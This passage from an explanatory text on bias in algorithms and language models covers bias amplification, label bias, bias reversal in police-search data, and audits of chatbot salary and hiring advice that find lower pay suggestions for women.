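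The team also compared the embedding with official statistics. For 50 occupations, they measured how strongly the word for the job was associated with female words, such as "she" and "daughter". This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women among American workers in that job. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with the name was 0.84. Nobody had given the embedding any employment data, but it still contained a rather accurate picture of who did which job, so historical bias was present in the text too.

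These tests measured associations rather than decisions. In the preprint, the team tried to link the two using names from a famous experiment in which employers invited applicants with European American names to interview more often than applicants with African American names and identical résumés. The embedding placed the European American names closer to pleasant words, but the team had to make the big assumption that this closeness was a fair substitute for an interview invitation. The preprint's title also said that systems trained on language "necessarily" contain human biases. The published title dropped the word, and the experiments do not establish it, because they tested standard methods and not every possible one.

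The team also did not examine the web text behind GloVe. This matters little for an embedding, because it is calculated from which words occur together in the text, so its associations can only come from there. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, a 2018 paper, later presented a method for locating the sources of such biases in the training text.

Bias in a chatbot is harder to trace, because chatbots go through several stages of training and most companies do not publish the data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models and the version of the model produced by each stage. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 to write short stories about workers in 15 occupations, but did not specify whether the workers were men or women. They also checked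 how the same occupations appeared in the 2.1 million sample conversations used in the first stage of post-training.

In the sample conversations, most of the occupations appeared mainly with men. In the stories, however, women were more common than in the real American workforce for all but the most male-dominated jobs, and each stage of post-training made them more common still. After the last stage, the odds that the worker was a woman were 3.14 times what they had been after pretraining. (If a job had been evenly split before, 76 percent of its workers would now be women.) Words for women outnumbered words for men in the sample conversations by only 7.7 percent, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the change. Post-training raised the share of women across occupations, but the pretrained model's stereotypes about which jobs are men's and which are women's remained.

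That study compared the stories with post-training data only. For pretraining, Gadhia and colleagues cite Thaler and colleagues (2026), who traced links between gender and occupation from Dolma, the text collection used to pretrain an earlier OLMo model, into the model's output. The links were stronger in the output than in the text. The two studies suggest that pretraining text supplies the pattern and that later training can shift the overall level without erasing the pattern. A surplus of women in stories is also poor evidence about pay, because a model may write about many female managers and still suggest lower salaries for them.

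### When a model exaggerates its data

Thaler and colleagues' result is an example of bias amplification, which *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) defines as output that is more biased than the data a model was trained on. The pay model reproduces the $10,000 gap exactly with the sex column and partly without it, so it doesn't amplify the bias. Amplification can begin when somebody uses such a prediction to make a choice.

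Suppose salaries in the invented company follow a bell curve. Then about 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women earn more than $95,000. A second model predicts whether each employee earns more than that, using only the employee's sex. Predicting "yes" for a man is right 60 percent of the time, so the most accurate model predicts "yes" for every man and, by the same reasoning, "no" for every woman. This turns a 60/40 split in the records into a 100/0 split in the predictions. A model that predicted "yes" at random for 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women would preserve the original split, but it would be right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Choosing the more accurate model therefore exaggerates the gap.

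Deleting the sex column does not solve this either. If the model has only the career break to use, its most accurate prediction is no for everyone who took one and yes for everyone else. It then predicts yes for 90 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women, a difference of 50 percentage points, compared with 20 in the records. Always choosing the likelier option exaggerates the gap most when the model has little information about each person. If job title and length of service determined pay almost completely, the model could predict yes for nearly the right people, and the split would return to about 60/40.

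Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, were the first to measure this effect in systems that make several linked predictions about an image, such as what is happening and who is doing it. In one collection of labelled photographs, men were the cooks in 33 percent of the cooking pictures. After training, the model labelled the cook as a man in only 16 percent. For each activity, the researchers calculated the share of men among the people doing it,

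share = pictures with a man ÷ (pictures with a man + pictures with a woman)

and compared the share in the training labels with the share in the model's predictions for new pictures. On average, the imbalance towards whichever sex was already more common grew by 5 percentage points for activities. In a second collection, where the model recognised objects such as forks and keyboards, it grew by 3.6 points. Activities and objects that were lopsided to begin with became more so, by 7.2 and 8.1 points.

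Even in the study that made amplification famous, only 46 percent of the activities and 66 percent of the objects showed any. Zhao and colleagues also reduced it by about 40 to 48 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy, by requiring the predictions as a whole to stay near the ratios in the training data. For kitchens, the target was 33 percent men, the same share as in the training photographs, so the correction does not remove the imbalance already in those photographs.

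How much a text model exaggerates depends partly on how the program picks words from the probabilities the model calculates. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, T, which raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1, the program draws words in proportion to their probabilities, so a 60/40 split stays 60/40. At 0.5, the split becomes about 69/31, and as the temperature approaches zero, it approaches 100/0. The same model can therefore reproduce a stereotype or exaggerate it without any change in its training.

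The effect in practice may be milder. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, had an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5, write stories about people in 60 occupations. When the model always chose the most likely word, the share of female protagonists rose only from 78.6 to 81.7 percent. But the overall share can change little even when individual occupations change a lot, for example if nurses become all female and carpenters all male.

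Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. At each step, the default program of one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every open blank but keeps only the draws that had the highest probability. Unlikely words are therefore discarded more often, and the program draws again for those blanks. Che and colleagues calculated that this multiplies the odds in favour of the likelier option by about 2.3, so an option with a 40 percent probability would be chosen 22 percent of the time. A one-line code change removes this distortion by making the program choose which blanks to fill without regard to the words it has drawn.

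A second distortion came from filling in the most confident positions first, which tended to produce surrounding text that suggested a man before the first pronoun was settled. For stories about a manager, the model gave a 66 percent probability to a woman, but the default word-picking program wrote a woman in only 21 percent of them. Anyone who looked only at the finished stories would have blamed the training data for a distortion that the program caused.

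Other mismatches between data and output are harder to explain. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into languages where many words have a masculine and a feminine form. The training data favoured masculine forms overall, but none of the systems closely matched the data's ratio for individual words. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared a medical language model with its training text and found that 65.6 percent of the associations it tested contradicted the text. The audit calls this amplification, but an association that contradicts the training text can hardly be an exaggeration of it. The general-purpose model from which developers built ClinicalBERT seems at least as likely a source.

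Whether a model appears to exaggerate a gap also depends on the baseline. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared AI-generated pictures of people at work with labour statistics. One image generator, Gen-4, exaggerated the imbalance between men and women by 44 percent relative to American figures, while two others, Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2, reduced it. A generator could reproduce its training pictures perfectly and still exaggerate by this measure if those pictures were more stereotyped than the workforce. The training text of most commercial chatbots is secret, so outsiders who find a gap in salary advice can compare it with actual pay but can't tell how much the model added to the gap already in the text.

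## Predicting past decisions or predicting outcomes

A model trained to predict the decisions of prejudiced people will repeat their prejudice, as the popular phrase "bias in, bias out" suggests. It may not do so if it is trained to predict a later outcome, such as how well the people an employer hired did their jobs. In that case, data from a more prejudiced employer can even lead the model to favour the group the employer mistreated.

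### Programs that copied earlier decisions

The British medical school whose program repeated its old admissions decisions was St George's in London. The program did not use machine learning in the modern sense, although Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the old admission files as training data. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, studied how he and his fellow assessors sorted applications and wrote a program to imitate them. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that he modified it until, by 1979, it had 90 to 95 percent agreement with the selection panel. He adjusted the program by hand to match the panel's gradings, which a training program does automatically. The school took the close match as evidence that the program worked, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

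The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An official inquiry later found that the program could deduct 15 points from an applicant for having a non-European name, and that it deducted three points on average for being a woman.

A junior administrator, William Evans, objected in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Two years later Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to pass while Evans was entering applications, and asked him to enter the same candidate twice. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (2020), Collier recalls that the candidate scored 19 as a white man, enough for an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. Higher scores were worse in Collier's account, while IEEE Spectrum describes points being taken off, but the difference of 18 matches the sum of its 15-point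 and three-point deductions. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality. Its inquiry found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year might have lost an interview because of their sex or race. A minister's answer in Hansard, the record of Parliament (*St. George's Medical School*, 1988), confirms that the school accepted the finding and revised its procedures. St George's was probably not the worst offender. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12 percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster, another London school. But Franglen had put the discrimination at St George's into a program, which Collier could test in a few minutes.

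The better-known case is Amazon's résumé tool, described by Dastin (2018) in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on accounts from five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models for different jobs and locations to pick out the best applicants from their résumés. The team trained them on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

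Amazon discovered the problem itself in 2015. It made the models neutral to the terms it had found but could not rule out that they would use other terms in the same way, and it had disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters made the problem public in 2018. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

The usual explanation is that the models copied hiring decisions that favoured men. This is plausible, but Dastin does not report what label the team used. The models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, which they presumably would not have done if they had accurately copied past hiring decisions. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) suggests another explanation. If a model has no information about a characteristic that matters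 for the job, and that characteristic is more common in one sex, the model can use words that indicate sex as a proxy for it, even when the labels are fair.

Both mechanisms appear in an experiment by Isley and colleagues with 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. A model trained on the applications' text and the officers' scores rated an application somewhat higher when the researchers changed its names and pronouns to a woman's. Yet the officers' own scores showed no significant difference between men and women once the researchers adjusted for a detailed list of qualifications. The researchers then raised the men's scores in the training data and lowered the women's. The larger these changes were, the more the model favoured men. When the average shift reached 2.5 points in each direction, a policy of admitting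 the top fifth by predicted score selected almost no women.

### When prejudice produces favourable data

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, tested the slogan with a mathematical model of police searches. They assumed three things.

One is selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision. The police find out whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search him, just as a firm finds out how well an applicant works only if it hires her. Another is that the officers have a taste for discrimination, so they act as if searching a Black pedestrian brought an extra reward. Finally, officers notice things that never enter the data, such as how nervous somebody looks. An officer searches a pedestrian when

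P(contraband | X, U, R) ≥ c − τ × R

X stands for the recorded facts, such as age and location, and U for what the officer notices but does not record. R is 1 for a Black pedestrian and 0 for a white one, c is the cost of a search relative to the value of a find, and τ is the strength of the prejudice. A larger τ lowers the threshold for searching Black pedestrians and does not change it for white pedestrians.

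Suppose 100 Black and 100 white pedestrians have the same recorded age and location, and behave alike. In each group, 20 people look very nervous, and 50 percent of them carry contraband. Another 30 look slightly nervous, and 20 percent of them carry it. The remaining 50 look calm, and 4 percent of them carry it. That makes 18 carriers in each group. With c at 40 percent, officers search only the 20 very nervous white pedestrians and find contraband on 10.

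A data scientist now trains an algorithm on the records, which include race but not nervousness. Its predictions for Black pedestrians depend on the officers' prejudice and on what the algorithm is trained to predict.

| Threshold for searching Black pedestrians | Searched | Found with contraband | Prediction if the target is contraband, among those searched | Prediction if the target is the search itself | Prediction if unsearched people count as carrying nothing |
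|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no prejudice) | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 15% | 50 | 16 | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| 0% (search everyone) | 100 | 18 | 18% | 100% | 18% |

For white pedestrians the three predictions are always 50, 20 and 10 percent, as in the top row.

When the algorithm is trained on searches to predict who is carrying contraband, more prejudice against Black pedestrians lowers their predicted risk. Unprejudiced officers search only the most suspicious people, so the algorithm overestimates the risk for everybody else. Officers who search Black pedestrians indiscriminately remove this error for Black pedestrians only. In the bottom row, the algorithm's estimate is exactly right for Black pedestrians and almost three times too high for white pedestrians. A police force that searched the people with the highest predicted risk would search white pedestrians first.

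Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". Their Theorem 1 states that, for any set of recorded facts, the predicted risk for Black pedestrians falls or stays the same as τ rises, while the prediction for white pedestrians does not change. The proof starts from the fact that the rate of finds among searched people equals the rate in their whole group plus the average amount that the searched people's unrecorded behaviour adds. A higher τ lowers the threshold for searching Black pedestrians, which brings in people whose unrecorded behaviour adds less, so the average falls.

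The slogan is right again if the data scientist trains the algorithm to predict searches. By Theorem 2, the predicted chance of a search rises or stays the same as the officers become more prejudiced, because the algorithm is now predicting their prejudice along with everything else that affects searches. Theorem 3 gives the same result when the data scientist keeps everyone in the data and records unsearched people as carrying nothing. In the bottom row of the example, recording them this way produces 18 percent for Black pedestrians, which is correct, and 10 percent for white pedestrians, which is too low because officers did not search the other eight white carriers.

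Hiring works the same way, except that prejudice produces fewer labels for the disadvantaged group instead of more. If managers hire Black applicants only when they seem exceptional, those they hire will tend to be better than their résumés suggest. A model trained on the performance of past employees will then predict higher performance for Black applicants than if the managers had been fair. These predictions are too high, but the error favours the group the managers discriminated against.

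The result compares more prejudiced decision-makers with less prejudiced ones, and it does not establish that any particular algorithm is fair. It also depends on all three assumptions. If officers relied only on recorded facts, for example, their prejudice would change how many people they searched but not how often they found something among people with the same recorded facts. If race is deleted from the inputs but other columns reveal it completely, the reversal still occurs, so the proxies that reproduce a pay gap in predictions would here preserve the correction. If those columns reveal race only partly, more prejudice can widen or narrow the gap between the groups. Rambachan and Roth add that prejudice based on stereotypes, rather than a taste, might lead to different conclusions.

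They illustrated the theorems with data from New York's stop-and-frisk program, in which police made more than four million stops between 2008 and 2013 and searched people in over 350,000 of them. The researchers kept only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people that had led to a search, so they knew the result of each. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, as the information missing from the data. Using half of the searches, they estimated how likely a person was to carry contraband. In the other half, they treated people whose estimated likelihood fell below a chosen threshold as if nobody had searched them. They moved the thresholds for the two races in opposite directions, keeping half of the searches each time but raising the share of Black people among those searched from 80 to 95 percent.

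All three predictions of the theory held. As the artificial prejudice grew, fewer Black people fell in the riskier half when the algorithm predicted contraband among those searched, and more did with either of the other targets. The exercise shows that the effect appears in realistic data, but it is not evidence that New York's officers behaved as the model assumes, because the researchers applied the model's search rule themselves. The original officers had also already chosen whom to search, so the researchers could undo some searches but could not add any that were never made.

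### An outcome that carries the bias

Bias reversal also requires an outcome measured without bias. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that bias reversal would fail if officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored what they found on white ones. Subtler failures are probably more common, and the best-documented one involved no dishonesty.

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses, and use algorithms to decide who needs it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm at a large teaching hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients with risk scores in the top 3 percent qualified for the help automatically. Doctors considered whether other patients above the 55th percentile should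 get it too. The researchers compared each score with the patient's later health, as shown by diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

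The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Black patients received less care, so their bills were lower, and the algorithm treated lower bills as a sign of lower need. Comparing the accuracy of the cost predictions for the two groups would not have revealed this problem, which is called label bias.

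To see how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained new models that differed only in the label they predicted. They used two-thirds of their data for training and the rest for testing.

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
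| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, to 26.7 percent. The patients selected this way also accounted for less of the total bill, so an insurer that cared only about costs would lose something by switching. The share was well below the 46.5 percent in the simulation, at least partly because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a model has to predict them.

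The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, and the same inputs and training method, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less. Of the patients who enrolled at the hospital, 19.2 percent were Black, and the share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked people at random within each score band.

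*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a label is biased, giving a model more inputs can make it worse at predicting the quantity of interest. In the admissions experiment, Isley and colleagues compared a model that used only scores on a list of relevant qualifications with one that also used the full text. The model with the full text predicted the doctored scores better but the original scores worse.

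### When algorithms discriminate less than people

An algorithm can be biased and still be an improvement on the people it replaces. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues this, first on the grounds that discrimination by an algorithm is easier to prove. A manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason or may not know it. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run it again, and can inspect the training data and what it was trained to predict. Collier ran the simplest version of this test at St George's, which nobody could have done with the panel at Westminster.

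Kleinberg and colleagues do not think these benefits come automatically. Firms would have to keep the training data and the records of how they built the algorithm, and let investigators examine them. The algorithm's builders would also have to choose the right target and data, since past discrimination can enter through either. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that under these conditions the algorithm at least removes the prejudice of an unstructured human decision, because it has none of its own.

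They would sometimes give the algorithm the protected attribute, as would Baumann, whose simulated admissions model needed to know group membership to correct for a faulty test. If teachers' recommendation letters underrate Black students, for instance, an algorithm that knows students' race can detect this by comparing the letters with later college grades. But if the college's professors were as prejudiced as the teachers, the grades would match the letters and the bias would go undetected.

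*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines how judges in New York City decide whether to jail defendants before trial. An algorithm that ranks defendants' risk more accurately than the judges do could in principle allow the city to jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people would benefit most, because they made up nine-tenths of the jail population. The gain comes from better predictions in general, so it would be possible even if the judges had no racial prejudice. The figure is an estimate, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The gain also depends on training the algorithm on defendants' behaviour rather than on the judges' decisions. The researchers did train a model on the judges' decisions, but they used it to study the judges' mistakes, and concluded that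 judges respond to noise as if it were information.

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested the claim in hiring. A large company trained an algorithm to predict which applicants for software jobs would pass its interviews, then let it overrule human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates whom only the algorithm picked were 14 percent more likely to pass a double-blind interview and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners picked. Once hired, they were also more productive. The algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

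Cowgill attributes this partly to the screeners' inconsistency, and a small example shows why inconsistency could help. Suppose a recruiter chooses 100 times between a candidate from an elite college and one from elsewhere. The elite candidates would pass the interview 40 percent of the time and the others 60 percent, but the recruiter prefers elite colleges and picks the other candidate only 30 times. The elite candidates then collect 28 passes (70 × 0.4) and the others 18 (30 × 0.6). If the company's data count everyone without an interview as a failure, as in Cowgill's model, an algorithm trained on them will rank the elite candidates higher. If the recruiter's moods lead him to pick the other candidate 45 times, the elite candidates get 22 passes and the others 27, so the algorithm will rank the others higher. The ranking changes once he picks the other candidate more than 40 times. The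 algorithm can therefore correct the recruiter's prejudice only if he is erratic enough.

Cowgill expects algorithms trained this way to reduce bias more often than they eliminate it. A firm can also gather the missing evidence deliberately. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) built a résumé screener that gives weight to uncertainty about an applicant's potential, which helps groups the firm has rarely hired. They found that it improved the quality of the candidates selected.

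Cowgill also warns against judging an algorithm by its weights alone. An algorithm can subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if the human screeners penalised them more. This is a good reason to replace the screeners with the algorithm, but a weaker reason to keep the penalty, since inexperienced applicants may not deserve one.

### A salary is a decision

Pay is more like the St George's gradings than like contraband, because somebody at the invented company decided each salary or agreed to it in a negotiation. Paying the salary doesn't show whether the amount was right. When an officer searches an innocent person, the records show that the search found nothing, but when a manager underpays a woman by $10,000, the only direct result is a lower wage bill. She may leave for a better offer, which would be some evidence that she was underpaid, but other employers'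 offers are also decisions about pay, and if most of them underpay women, she may never get one.

Theorem 2 therefore describes a model that predicts salaries. The more the company underpays women, the less the model predicts for them, and no separate outcome counteracts this. Selective hiring can hide some of the underpayment. If the company hired only exceptional women and paid them the same as ordinary men, the payroll would show no gap, although the women would deserve more.

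Job performance looks like a better target. Men and women at the invented company do the job equally well, so a model trained on a fair measure of performance would predict the same average performance for both. The company would still have to decide how much to pay for each level of performance, but if it used one scale for everyone, the $10,000 gap would disappear from the model's recommendations.

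A fair measure of work is hard to find. Many employers have only supervisors' ratings, which Obermeyer and colleagues list among the labels affected by race and gender bias. The people who rate women's work may also decide what those women are paid.

Biased hiring and biased ratings can also shift women's recorded scores in opposite directions. Suppose that, at another firm, the men it hired would average 70 on a fair test of performance, and the women, who had to meet a higher standard to be hired, would average 76. If supervisors mark women down by 4 points, their recorded average is 72 and a model will still rate them above the men. If supervisors mark them down by 10, the average is 66 and the model will rate them below the men. Someone who has only the ratings cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the hiring and how much from the supervisors. Counting sales or finished projects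 avoids the supervisor's opinion, but a saleswoman's total still depends on which customers her manager gave her.

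## What language models say about pay and hiring

A chatbot's salary advice comes from a huge body of training text and from post-training, not from a single payroll or set of performance ratings. Most developers publish neither the text nor the ratings used in post-training, so outside researchers rely on audit studies. Most of these audits find that chatbots recommend lower salaries for women than for men, but many of the same chatbots favour women when asked whom to interview.

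### Salary targets and negotiating priorities

The audit by Born and colleagues, in which chatbots recommended higher salaries for men, ran 86,000 queries in two experiments. The larger, with 80,000 queries, signalled sex only through names and pronouns and tested four models released between November 2024 and March 2026: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Llama had the smallest gap, recommending $1,594 more for men, and Claude's gap was about ten times as large. The average gap across the four models was $5,820, but Born and colleagues place little emphasis on it because it depends on how the models are weighted.

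The models also gave men more room to bargain. Claude recommended a salary range $60,596 wide to men and $53,704 wide to women, and the other three models also recommended wider ranges to men.

The models' advice on what to negotiate besides salary differed between women and men. In the smaller experiment, the researchers asked open-ended questions on behalf of managers and consultants aged 35 or 45, then counted the terms that the models suggested negotiating. Health insurance and pensions came up about equally often for both sexes. But 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the larger experiment, the models ranked a fixed list of 25 terms. Remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women, while company shares and help with relocation ranked higher for men. The rankings differed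 significantly for every term except wellness programs.

Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the less priority the models gave it for men compared with women. The rank correlation was −0.71, where −1 means exactly opposite orderings. The prompts had not mentioned children or family plans.

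If women value flexible work more on average, a model that suggests it to them first may be making a reasonable guess. But Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has disclosed no preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is right. They add that workplace norms and expected childcare shape the preferences themselves, and they cite research in which the difference between men's and women's stated preferences shrank once people saw what family-friendly terms would cost them in later pay. Average preferences also justify the difference in suggested terms better than the difference in suggested salary, because a woman who wants to work from home can still open negotiations with the same figure as a man.

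The audit by Sorokovikova and colleagues tested four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus) and found little bias in exam answers but much more in salary advice. It found 111 significant differences in 400 salary comparisons, but only 40 of those comparisons were between men and women. For each of ten posts, the researchers compared one pair of sexes, six pairs of ethnic groups and three pairs of migrant types. The effects also seem to add up. When the researchers combined the identities with the highest average salary figures into a "male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee", the models suggested a significantly higher salary for the expatriate in 35 of 40 comparisons.

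News coverage of this study made one pair of numbers famous. TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* reported that ChatGPT's o3 model told a male medical specialist in Denver to ask for $400,000 and an otherwise identical woman to ask for $280,000. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) also gave the figures, and a blog post, Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, criticised that coverage. The paper does not list o3 among its five models. Even for a model in the study, a single pair would be weak evidence, because chatbots often give different figures when asked the same question again, which is why Sorokovikova and colleagues asked each question 30 times.

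Many things besides a candidate's sex also change the advice. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested four versions of ChatGPT available in mid-2024. They sent each version 98,800 prompts about an opening offer for a new employee, varying the person's pronouns, university and degree subject. Pronouns made a statistically significant difference in all four versions, but a smaller one than the other attributes did. The largest differences came from the version of ChatGPT and from whether the prompt spoke for the employee or the employer. These larger differences do more than the pronoun gap to make the advice unreliable, but only the pronoun gap puts women as a group at a disadvantage.

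### Identical careers in different words

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, studied the employer's side. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public dataset and made twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, both in the role of an ordinary recruiter and in that of a senior human resources expert with fairness training. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Although the study appeared in late 2026, it provides little evidence about the newest systems, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5.

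The men's versions had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. The gaps ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the women's average. For scale, Keita and colleagues mention the EU rule that requires a joint pay assessment when an employer cannot justify a gap of at least 5 percent. That rule applies to wages people receive, so it does not make smaller gaps in a model's estimates acceptable. Differences between racial groups were less consistent. In the recruiter role, GPT-3.5 showed significant differences in 19 of 30 comparisons between groups, and Llama showed none.

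The versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. In one example, the woman was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while the man was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". The researchers chose such words because people often describe women and men this way, but the main result therefore mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of the names and pronouns. To separate the two, the researchers also paired men's names with the women's wording, and women's names with the men's wording, for 300 of the résumés. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so this test covers four models.

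| Model | Effect of a man's name, title and pronouns (recruiter) | Effect of the men's wording (recruiter) | Effect of a man's name, title and pronouns (senior expert) | Effect of the men's wording (senior expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | −0.19% (not significant) | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45% (not significant) | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
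| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47% (not significant) | +2.85% |

The men's wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, regardless of the name on the résumé, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. In those four cases, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

It is debatable whether the wording effect counts as discrimination. "Technical lead" may simply indicate a better-paid job than "people manager", and Keita and colleagues acknowledge that some of their phrases are professionally relevant. But if applicants or their referees describe equal work differently depending on the applicant's sex, the wording is a proxy for sex, and it remains after an employer removes names from résumés.

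The models also wrote short recommendations, which contained more adjectives about warmth and fewer about assertiveness when the candidate was a woman. To a large extent, the models were repeating or responding to words that the researchers had put into the résumés. When the researchers changed the name and kept the wording, only one of 16 measurements changed significantly, and it moved in the opposite direction. Without this comparison, auditors could mistake the difference in adjectives for a stereotype in the model.

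### When the gap disappears or favours women

The pay gap almost disappears when language models invent workers instead of advising real ones. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium create more than 1.5 million fictional American workers in 41 occupations, each with a sex and a salary. They compared the salaries of men and women in the same occupation. The median gap across occupations was zero in three of the models and $750 in Gemini, compared with $7,592 in official statistics. Among real software developers, men earn about $14,000 more than women, but three of the models gave both the same salary.

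These models evidently do not give every woman they describe a lower salary, even though their training text must mention the well-documented pay gap many times. But the comparison covers only 11 to 24 occupations per model, because official figures were available for just 25 and a model had to produce both men and women in an occupation for their pay to be compared. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral made every worker the same sex. A model can also show no pay gap within occupations but a large one overall, if it puts women mostly into lower-paid jobs.

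The studies also gave the models different tasks. A model asked about a typical electrician can answer with the typical salary for electricians, and the models did follow the official ranking of occupations by pay fairly well. When someone asks for personal advice, the model may adjust the figure to that person. This difference may explain why the two kinds of study disagree, but these results can't confirm it because the studies also used different models and prompts.

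Other audits find that models recommend hiring women more often than men but suggest lower pay for them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models on the same 120 résumés with different names or pronouns, asking separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Across the models, women were 14.46 percent more likely to be recommended for hiring than men with identical résumés, and their qualifications were generally rated higher. Most of the models still suggested lower pay for women, with GPT-4 and Gemini the exceptions. The paper grew out of a 2024 thesis and covers models from that period or earlier, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

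The pay gaps in that study were modest. The largest was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men. Across all industries combined, the gap was under 3 cents. Prompting the models to give reasons or to be fair did not consistently reduce bias, and asking for reasons also made them less willing to hire anyone.

A bias in someone's favour does not always benefit them. Sorokovikova and colleagues asked models to check answers to exam questions and told them whether a man or a woman had given each answer. Wherever the difference was statistically significant, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, including when it was wrong, and a student whose wrong answers are accepted learns less.

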